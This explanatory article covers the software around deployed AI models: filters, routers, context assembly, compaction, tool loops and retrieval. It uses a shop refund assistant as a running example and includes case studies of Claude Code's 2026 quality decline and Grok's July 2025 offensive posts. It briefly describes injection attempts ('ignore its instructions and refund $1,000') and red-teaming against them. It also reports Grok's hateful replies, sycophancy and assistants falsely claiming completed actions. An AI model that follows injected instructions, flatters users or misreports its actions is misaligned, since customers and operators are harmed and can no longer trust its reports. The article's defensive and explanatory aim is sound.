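# How orchestration, retrieval, moderation filters and user feedback shape deployed AI systems

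## What surrounds the model in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is a product that people use through an app, a website or another program, and that contains at least one trained AI model. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and the help windows on shopping sites. The model generates the text, but other software shapes much of what the user sees. That software writes instructions for the model, fetches documents, screens incoming and outgoing messages, sometimes picks which of several models will reply, and records whether the user liked the result. Developers can change any of these parts without changing the model, and the product may then behave quite differently.

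### Model and system

The model at the centre is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers (the weights) and a specification of how to calculate with them. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The trained model takes text as input and produces text as output. On its own, it cannot check an order, open a web page or recall what a customer wrote last week, so other software has to add that information to its input.

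A deployed AI system is a model plus the software around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The model and the system can come from different companies, as when one firm's customer service chatbot runs on another firm's model.

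Regulators need a more precise boundary between model and system, because the EU's AI Act puts different duties on companies that provide models and companies that provide systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found the boundary very unclear, so they proposed that a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters or of the architecture needed to run them. The model therefore includes its weights and any adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained and attached to an existing model. The test excludes the developer's written instructions, the documents a system looks up, and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.

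Filters are harder to classify with this test. A list of banned words contains nothing trained, but many filters are small neural networks, and the paper's table lists the answer for filters as "yes in some cases". It is probably easiest to think of a trained filter as a second model in the same system, with its own weights and mistakes.

Companies' terms don't reliably distinguish a model from the system around it, and a product advertised as a "model" often includes other components. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product.

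Researchers call products that combine parts in this way compound AI systems. Databricks' *What Are Compound AI Systems?* follows a blog post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab in defining them as systems that handle AI tasks with several interacting components. Stryker, in IBM's *What are compound AI systems?*, dates the post to 2024 and describes it as an early, clear account of the idea. The Berkeley researchers proposed that organisations might get better results by combining language models with retrieval systems, agents and outside tools, each suited to a particular job, than by relying on one large model. Databricks and IBM both sell software for building such systems, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. But researchers adopted the term too. A *Compound AI Systems Workshop* (2024) followed within months, and surveys of the field had appeared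 by the next year.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer bought a pair of boots for $90 five weeks ago and the sole has come loose. She opens the shop's chat assistant and asks for her money back. The shop pays a model developer for access to a model and has built the assistant around it. The orchestration layer is the software that assembles the model's input, sets its options, runs its tools and passes results from one part of the assistant to the next.

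Many products leave out some of the steps below or run them in another order. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to AI systems for criminal investigators, sorts a system's parts by whether they run before, during, after or independently of the model's work. Much of the detail here comes from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which uses refunds as an example throughout. In OpenAI's guide, an agent is a system in which a language model directs a series of steps and can act through other software.

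The customer's message first goes through a moderation filter, a classifier separate from the main model that screens requests or answers and can block, flag or redirect them. OpenAI recommends combining several checks. One small model checks whether the message is on topic, and another checks for attempts at manipulation, such as a message telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A general moderation service covers hate and harassment, and simple rules limit the message's length or reject listed terms. If the message fails any check, the customer gets a stock refusal. A filter can wrongly block an angry but harmless complaint (a false positive) or let the $1,000 trick through (a false negative). Filters also take time, so OpenAI's toolkit by default starts the main model while the checks are still running and interrupts it if the message fails one.

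A router then chooses which model will handle the request and passes along the message, usually with the conversation so far. Routing is used mostly to reduce cost and delay. A small, fast model can identify what a customer wants, while a decision about a refund may justify a more capable one. In OpenAI's example, the router is itself a language model, a "triage" agent that reads the message and hands the conversation to an agent for orders, sales or technical support. Each of these agents has its own instructions and tools, so a routing mistake can leave the customer with an assistant that can't issue refunds. Some systems also use a fallback, handing a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model instead of refusing it.

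Next, the orchestration layer assembles the context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its answer. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, such as to be polite, stick to the shop's business and never promise a refund before checking the order. After that come the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps some facts about the customer. OpenAI suggests a template with blanks for details such as the customer's name and how long she has been a member, so that one set of instructions can serve many situations. The context is the model's only source of information about this particular customer, so if the software trims an early message to save space, the model can't use that message in its answer.

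The shop's returns policy also has to be in the context, because the model's training data may contain an old version of it or none at all. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a request and adds them to the context before the model answers. A component called the retriever takes a query, which may be the customer's own words or a rewritten version, ranks the documents in a collection by relevance and passes on the top few passages. For the boots, the useful passage would be the one on faulty goods. A passage on unwanted goods, with its 30-day limit, would look similar but lead to the opposite answer.

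The model reads the context and produces text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and the details to give it, and the orchestration layer carries it out. In OpenAI's example, the orders agent has two tools, one that looks up the status of an order and one that starts a refund. When the model calls the lookup tool, the software fetches the order record, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool or produces a designated final output. An error or a limit on the number of turns can also end it.

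The two tools carry very different risks, because looking up an order changes nothing and a refund moves money. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by whether it can alter records, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The system can then pause high-risk actions for an extra check or hand them to a person. Our shop might refund $90 automatically but send a $900 claim to a member of staff. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists ways this kind of assistant can fail: it may make up a refund policy, process the wrong refund, or tell the customer it has done something it has not.

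An output filter checks the draft reply before the customer sees it. It can be the same kind of classifier as the input filter, applied to the model's text instead of the user's. It might catch another customer's address, or language the shop would not want under its name, and it can pass the reply on, edit it or replace it. If the model has already triggered the refund, the filter cannot reverse it and can change only what the customer reads about it.

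The interface then formats the answer for a phone or a browser and displays it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The system may also store the exchange in a log or in a memory that later conversations can draw on. Clicking a button doesn't change the answer already on the screen, and the rating's later effect depends on who collects it. The shop might use ratings to find confusing help pages and rewrite them. If the ratings reach the model's developer, they can become part of a reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely than others. Either way, the product now has a feedback loop, in which its outputs influence the data or context that later shapes its behaviour. Customers presumably like being told yes, so such a loop could lead the system to say yes when it should say no.

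### Who can change the parts, and how fast

The system's configuration is the versions and settings of all these parts at a given moment. Only changing the main model's weights requires retraining it. Several parties control the rest, roughly as follows for a shop that rents its model.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model developer | New training and a new release |
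| System prompt, tools, temperature | Company building the product | An edit to text, code or settings |
| Documents for retrieval | Company building the product, or outside publishers if the system searches the web | An edit to a page, at any time |
| Filters | Model developer, company building the product, or both | An edit for rules; retraining of the filter for a classifier |
| Router | Whoever operates the choice of models | New rules, or retraining of the router |
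| Messages, uploaded files, ratings | User | Nothing beyond ordinary use |

Developers can change a system prompt much faster than they can retrain a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both kinds of change at a company that controls the model and the product. In about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and each one involved new training. When the April 2025 update turned out to flatter users, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Our shop could have rewritten its own system prompt just as quickly, but it could not have repaired the model's weights.

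Developers can change these systems quickly, but the process is often unsystematic. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of methods for tuning these systems, found that fitting one to a particular use still took a lot of human work, often by trial and error with prompt templates and the order of steps. A shop's assistant may therefore go through many small revisions between releases of its underlying model, and people outside the shop would hear about few of them.

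Developers who control what surrounds a model can also be held legally responsible for its output. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model without changing the model itself, and they argued that its ability to write sexual content came with it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court focused on what the developers had done around the model, including how they had changed the system prompts and set the safety constraints, and treated those choices as evidence that they had deliberately steered the chatbot towards explicit conversations.

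### Tests before release

A pre-deployment test is any evaluation that developers or outsiders run before a model or system reaches its users. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. GPQA Diamond, for example, contains difficult science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software faults to repair. Because the tasks stay the same, developers can easily compare one version with the next. In 2025, OpenAI used benchmarks to check mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The shop could build a small benchmark from old refund requests, each paired with the correct decision.

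Benchmarks measure performance on questions somebody thought to include. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make a model or system misbehave, sometimes with the help of other AI models. A red team at the shop would try the $1,000 trick in fifty wordings, or hide an instruction inside a photographed receipt. OpenAI also had experienced staff spend time with each new model and report how it felt to use. These sessions, which the company informally called "vibe checks", were meant to catch things the scored tests had missed.

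The last step is usually a small trial with real users, known as an A/B test. A limited number of people get the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the company compares the two groups. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The trial is already a limited release, and it gives developers their first view of the new version under ordinary use. Any of these methods can test the model alone or the whole application around it. Singapore AISI warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once a company has added its own documents, filters and tools.

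## How do instructions, context and tools change what the same model does?

The orchestration layer controls what a model reads and what happens to its output. Researchers usually call this software a "harness" or a "scaffold". *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of such software on medical tasks, defines it as three procedures that run in a loop. The first, *C*, builds a context *c* = *C*(*s*) from the current state *s*, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model then produces an output with a probability that depends on *c*. The second, *U*, carries out any action in that output and updates the state. The third, *T*, determines whether the loop stops or repeats.

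If the weights, the settings and the context all stay the same, the model should give the same probabilities every time.

### Building the context

Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, is a useful example because its code is public. Suppose a programmer asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what goes in front of that request, in this order:

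1. a system message, which OpenAI's server supplies
2. descriptions of the tools, such as a shell for running commands, a web search and anything the programmer has connected
3. Codex's basic instructions, which differ from model to model
4. rules on which folders Codex may change, whether it may use the network and when it must ask permission
5. any extra instructions from the programmer's settings and project files, with the more specific ones later
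6. the current folder and the type of shell

Some products also add stored memories of the user. Each item in Codex's list has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give that item. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). A programmer can therefore give a sentence more weight by putting it in a settings file that Codex labels "developer" than by typing it into the chat.

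The rules in the fourth item are text, but Codex also enforces them on its own shell tool. It does not enforce them on tools from other suppliers, which have to provide their own protection.

### The tool loop

Codex runs the same kind of loop as the shop's refund assistant. The model might first call a command that prints the README. Codex then adds the call and its result to the end of the context and runs the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Everything from the programmer's message to the final reply counts as one turn, and the next turn's context includes the earlier history.

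Reprocessing the full history each time would take a lot of computation. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse its earlier computation, but only up to the first point where the new context differs from the old one. Codex's developers therefore avoid editing earlier text. If the programmer moves to another folder, Codex adds a note at the end instead of changing the original line. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

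### Shortening long histories

Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle at once, counting input and output together. Even below that limit, models recall information less accurately as the context grows, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. This happens in all models, though more gradually in some than in others.

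Developers can delete old material from the context. Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation describes a feature that, by default, activates when the context passes 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest tool results, keeps the latest three and leaves a placeholder for each one it deletes. A related feature deletes old "thinking blocks", the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and a "keep" setting controls how many recent turns keep their thinking blocks.

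Compaction replaces the conversation history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. In the documentation's example, about 100,000 tokens shrink to 2,000 or 3,000. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the summary covers design decisions and unresolved bugs, and the software adds the five files that the model opened most recently. Codex also compacts automatically once a conversation passes a threshold.

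It's hard to know in advance which details will matter. If the programmer wrote in the first message that the payments folder was off limits, and the summary omits this, the model no longer has that instruction. In its standard summary prompt, Anthropic asks for the user's constraints and any promises made to the user, but it still considers compaction a poor fit for tasks that depend on exact recall of early details.

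### Setting the reasoning effort

The orchestration layer also sends settings with the context. One of them, reasoning effort, controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic's engineers write that longer thinking generally improves the output but takes more time and tokens. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, found that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. Those were 2025 models, and the balance may have changed since. Users can often choose the effort level, but the product needs a default, and many people never change it.

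### The decline of Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's earlier bugs, in August and September 2025, were in serving and routing.

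| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately. When it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the effort to high, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. It explained the change in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium.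 After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort and gave Opus 4.7 a still higher default.

The second change was meant to save money and time. When a session has been idle for over an hour, the cached computation has expired, so the provider has to process the whole history again when the user returns. Anthropic's engineers decided to reduce this work by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, the software also deleted old reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. It did this through the same "keep" setting that the documentation describes.

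The model's context still contained its edits and tool calls, but not its reasons for making them. If the user sent a follow-up message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task was deleted. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also kept changing the early part of the context, which made caching ineffective, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

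This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, which Anthropic called a corner case. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

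Idle sessions are common for at least some users. Willison (2026), in a blog note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 idle sessions open on one machine and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite of short, fresh sessions would miss most of that work.

While preparing for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the prompt for several weeks, and their evaluations showed no decline. During the later investigation, they used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method known as ablation. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line and concluded that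 it had damaged coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

Each change reached different users at different times. The first problem would not have affected users who had raised the effort by hand, and the second would not have affected those who never left a session idle. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback and at first could not reproduce the problems.

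To address these causes, Anthropic will have more of its staff use the exact public version instead of a version for testing new features. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, along with further ablations, and will apply instructions meant for one model only to that model. It will also give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and release them gradually. The company is improving its automated code review too. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code together with the other code it depended on, the model found the bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed.

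An outside audit gives this account some support. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings match the symptoms, though no one can tell from user-side logs which change caused which symptom. One user disputed a detail of the account, reporting that the word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others complained that Claude Code passed jobs to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which Anthropic's account does not cover.

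### Grok's offensive posts, July 2025

While the damage in Claude Code was to the quality of the work, a change in instructions at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, affected what its chatbot Grok wrote in public. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI (2025), in *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th, 2025*, blamed an update to code that ran before the model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added an old set of instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed the offensive replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the same explanation at length.

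xAI's staff used ablation too, and identified three lines as the main culprits. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand and reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Two of the three look harmless by themselves. Under a post about a recipe, they would probably have produced a friendly comment.

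Before a new model reaches Grok's users, xAI tests it alone and then inside the bot, with the bot's system prompt, its tools and a range of simulated X users. Those tests can't cover instructions that a later code change adds, and it is unclear from the statement whether the July 7 update was itself tested. xAI deleted the extra instructions, rewrote the surrounding code and ran simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts. It also added monitoring and new pre-release checks.

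xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying model, and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. This is good evidence that the instructions mattered, but outsiders can check only part of the story. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts that May, after someone changed the bot's prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported. Willison noticed that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history. Its absence fits xAI's explanation that separate, outdated code had inserted the text. It also means that the published prompts were an incomplete record of what the model had been reading.

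xAI's statement leaves out another change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had updated the published instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line may have contributed. Czopek also named Grok's training and the material it draws on as likely factors, so the appended text was probably not the whole cause.

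A week later, a tool result caused a smaller problem of the same kind. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, the model searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme about Grok's own earlier failure, and gave that as its answer. The search tool had worked as designed. In an explanation quoted by Willison, xAI says it changed the prompts to deal with the problem.

### The same model with different software

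Anthropic and xAI traced failures in live products back to their causes. A controlled comparison instead keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the orchestration software. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with four orchestration programs, including Codex, and four models. The researchers matched tool permissions and resource limits and ran every task four times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on 45 software repair tasks from SWE-bench.

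| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax M3 succeeded in 113 of 180 repair attempts with OpenCode and in 55 with Codex. The ranking of the models also changes with the program. DeepSeek beats MiniMax when both run in Codex but loses by 30 points when both run in OpenCode. MiniMax did better with Codex on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. It scored 87.0 with Codex and 21.0 with OpenCode, so a company that chose its software from the repair results alone would have chosen badly for that kind of work.

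Explaining such gaps is harder than measuring them. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks spread over several days, Kimi scored about 12 out of 100 with Codex or Pi and 70 with OpenCode. Crashes were not the reason, since nearly all the low-scoring runs ended normally and submitted gradable work. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, the model's reasoning at some point described a next action, but its output contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. Runs with this fault scored within 1.3 points of those without it, so something else must account for most of the gap.

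Other comparisons found smaller effects. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven programs with ten models on 274 simulated work tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst programs were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. Each combination ran only once per task, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

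One task illustrates how a gap can arise. The model had to collect documents from several people, one of whom had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. The programs Goose and Hermes gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same information about the attachments. With Goose, the model kept both documents. With Hermes, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. It later checked only the files it had saved, so it didn't notice the error.

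Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less when the software around them changed. Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* but found it only on easier questions. Starace registered the predictions before testing five models on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that call for web searches and reading files. Each model ran in three setups: a plain loop; a loop with separate prompts for planning, acting and rating progress; and a setup in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.

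On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst methods was 25 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with Opus scoring 56% with the worst method and 84% with the best. Perhaps a strong model can manage with almost any software when the task is easy for it.

The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

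The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of the same models matched across different programs, with higher values meaning a closer match. The result was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain. For coding, *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a study called Claw-SWE-Bench in which the choice of program moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

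The software around a model can also do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable source and cleans them. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The surrounding program retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scoring also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the answers with the true records, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.000 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

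Safety scores can also change with the software around a model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of orchestration, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the three kinds changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

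Some of that drop probably comes from the test itself, because the splitting step usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The effect also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A developer who tested the software with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

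## How does retrieval work, and when does it make answers more accurate?

Retrieved documents are another part of the context that can change between requests. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually raises accuracy a great deal, but the system can fail to find the right passage, or the model can fail to use it properly.

### From documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages, or chunks, because whole documents would fill the context with irrelevant text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. If a cut separates the heading "Faulty goods" in the shop's policy from the time limit below it, the retriever may return the limit without its heading, or miss it altogether.

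Next, a small neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. "My sole has come loose" and "defects in material or stitching" share no words, but their vectors should be close together.

When the customer writes, the software turns her message into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. If all vectors have length 1, the software can calculate the usual similarity score by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. In a simplified example with only two numbers per vector, the message might be (0.8, 0.6), the passage on faulty goods (0.6, 0.8) and the passage on unwanted goods (1, 0). The passage on faulty goods scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the one on unwanted goods scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80, so the right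 passage comes first.

Keyword search, an older method, scores passages by the words they share with the query. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard keyword method, BM25, with three vector retrievers, scoring each from 0 to 100 on how near the top it ranked relevant documents. On English documents, BM25 scored 75.6 and the best vector retriever 69.5. When an English question needed a document in another language, BM25 scored 13.4 and the best vector retriever 53.6. Many systems therefore use both keyword and vector retrieval.

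A reranker can then reorder the first results. It reads the query and a passage together, which is more accurate than comparing two vectors made separately but too slow for a whole collection. Do and colleagues added a reranker to one vector retriever and raised its ranking score from 64.5 to 78.9 on questions that depend on one fact.

Finally, the orchestration layer puts the best passages into the context, often with their source and date. If the product shows citations, each passage also has a label. The model can write this label next to a claim, and the interface can turn it into a link. This process doesn't check whether the passage supports the claim.

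### The formula from 2020

Lewis and colleagues expressed the process in one equation:

*p*(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the request, *z* a retrieved passage and *y* a possible answer. The left side is the probability that the system answers *x* with *y*. On the right, *p*(*z*|*x*) is the retriever's weight for passage *z*, calculated by taking the exponential of each similarity score and scaling the results to add up to 1. The term *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) is the probability that the language model writes *y* after reading *x* and *z*. The two sides are only approximately equal because the sum covers only the top few passages (five or ten in the original training).

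For the boots, suppose the retriever gives the passage on faulty goods a weight of 0.6 and the one on unwanted goods 0.4. Suppose also that the model approves the refund with probability 0.95 after reading the first passage and 0.10 after reading the second. The system approves the refund with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. A better retriever that gave the first passage a weight of 0.9 would raise that probability to 0.865 with the same language model.

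Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the part of the retriever that encodes queries. Products today often leave the model's weights unchanged and place all the top passages in a single context, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) treats as the standard method. No formula then sets how much each passage affects the answer, so a wrong passage ranked fifth may affect it as much as the right one ranked first.

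### How much retrieval helps

Changing the document collection can change a system's answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues built one index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked the same trained system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed in between. With the 2016 index, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 index, it correctly named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders.

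More recent models also gain a lot from retrieval. Do and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and used the web pages those articles cited as the document collection. On questions that depended on one fact, GPT-5 answered 39.4% correctly from memory and 83.5% with retrieval. Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, went from 7.7% to 73.5%, so retrieval removed most of the difference between them. Retrieval helped much less with questions that contained a false assumption. With it, GPT-5 identified about half of these questions, and GPT-4.1 only 2.8%. The collection contained the evidence for every question, which a company can't assume about its own files.

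Errors in finding a passage and errors in using it both reduce accuracy. Suppose a system finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model uses it correctly in 90% of those cases. The system then answers 81% of questions correctly (0.9 × 0.9). For another 9%, it finds the passage but the model misuses it. For the remaining 10%, the passage is missing. If the model declines to answer half of those and gets the rest wrong, the system answers 14% of all questions incorrectly and leaves 5% unanswered.

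Improving either step to 95% would raise the share of right answers to 85.5%. Better retrieval would leave 12% of answers wrong, while better use of the passages would leave 9.5% wrong, because the model would still decline to answer in 5% of cases instead of 2.5%.

Real models don't always fail when a necessary document is missing, since they may have learned the answer in training or be able to infer it from the documents they do have. The next table gives the percentages Do and colleagues measured when the top five results included all the necessary documents and when they didn't.

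| Model | All found: right / no answer / wrong | Not all found: right / no answer / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 / 1.8 / 15.5 | 55.4 / 26.5 / 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 / 3.4 / 22.4 | 38.4 / 30.6 / 31.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7 / 10.0 / 20.3 | 29.7 / 52.0 / 18.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 70.2 / 4.1 / 25.7 | 33.3 / 30.1 / 36.6 |

Do and colleagues recommend improving the retriever before paying for a larger model, which makes sense where searches often fail. But if retrieval succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5 kept the rates in the table, about 16% of its answers would be wrong, and nearly nine in ten of those errors would follow a successful search. Some of those errors may come from flawed questions, since human checkers judged 5% of a sample of the benchmark's questions to be malformed.

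### When the search misses the right passage

Vector search has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of *n* documents in which any set of *k* documents might be the right result for some query. They proved that the vectors then need at least this many numbers, *d*:

*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

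A collection of *n* documents contains C(*n*, *k*) different sets of *k* documents. Each set needs its own query vector, which must score every document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. These query vectors must lie some distance apart, and a space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, each vector needs at least 425 numbers for sets of 100 documents and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Large web search systems often use vectors with fewer than 1,000 numbers.

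Weller and colleagues also built a test of very easy questions, called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things that an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents are correct for each query. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results.

In a smaller version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents at once, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. The theorem can't explain the embedding models' failure, because 12 numbers per document are in principle enough for this version. Existing models evidently use their vectors much less efficiently than is mathematically possible.

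BM25 scored almost perfectly on the full test, but its score on the smaller version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". LIMIT is deliberately extreme because its queries ask for nearly every possible pair of the 46 people, and ordinary help pages are probably easier to search. But standard retrieval benchmarks test only a tiny fraction of the combinations that users could ask for.

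### Passages on the topic that lack the answer

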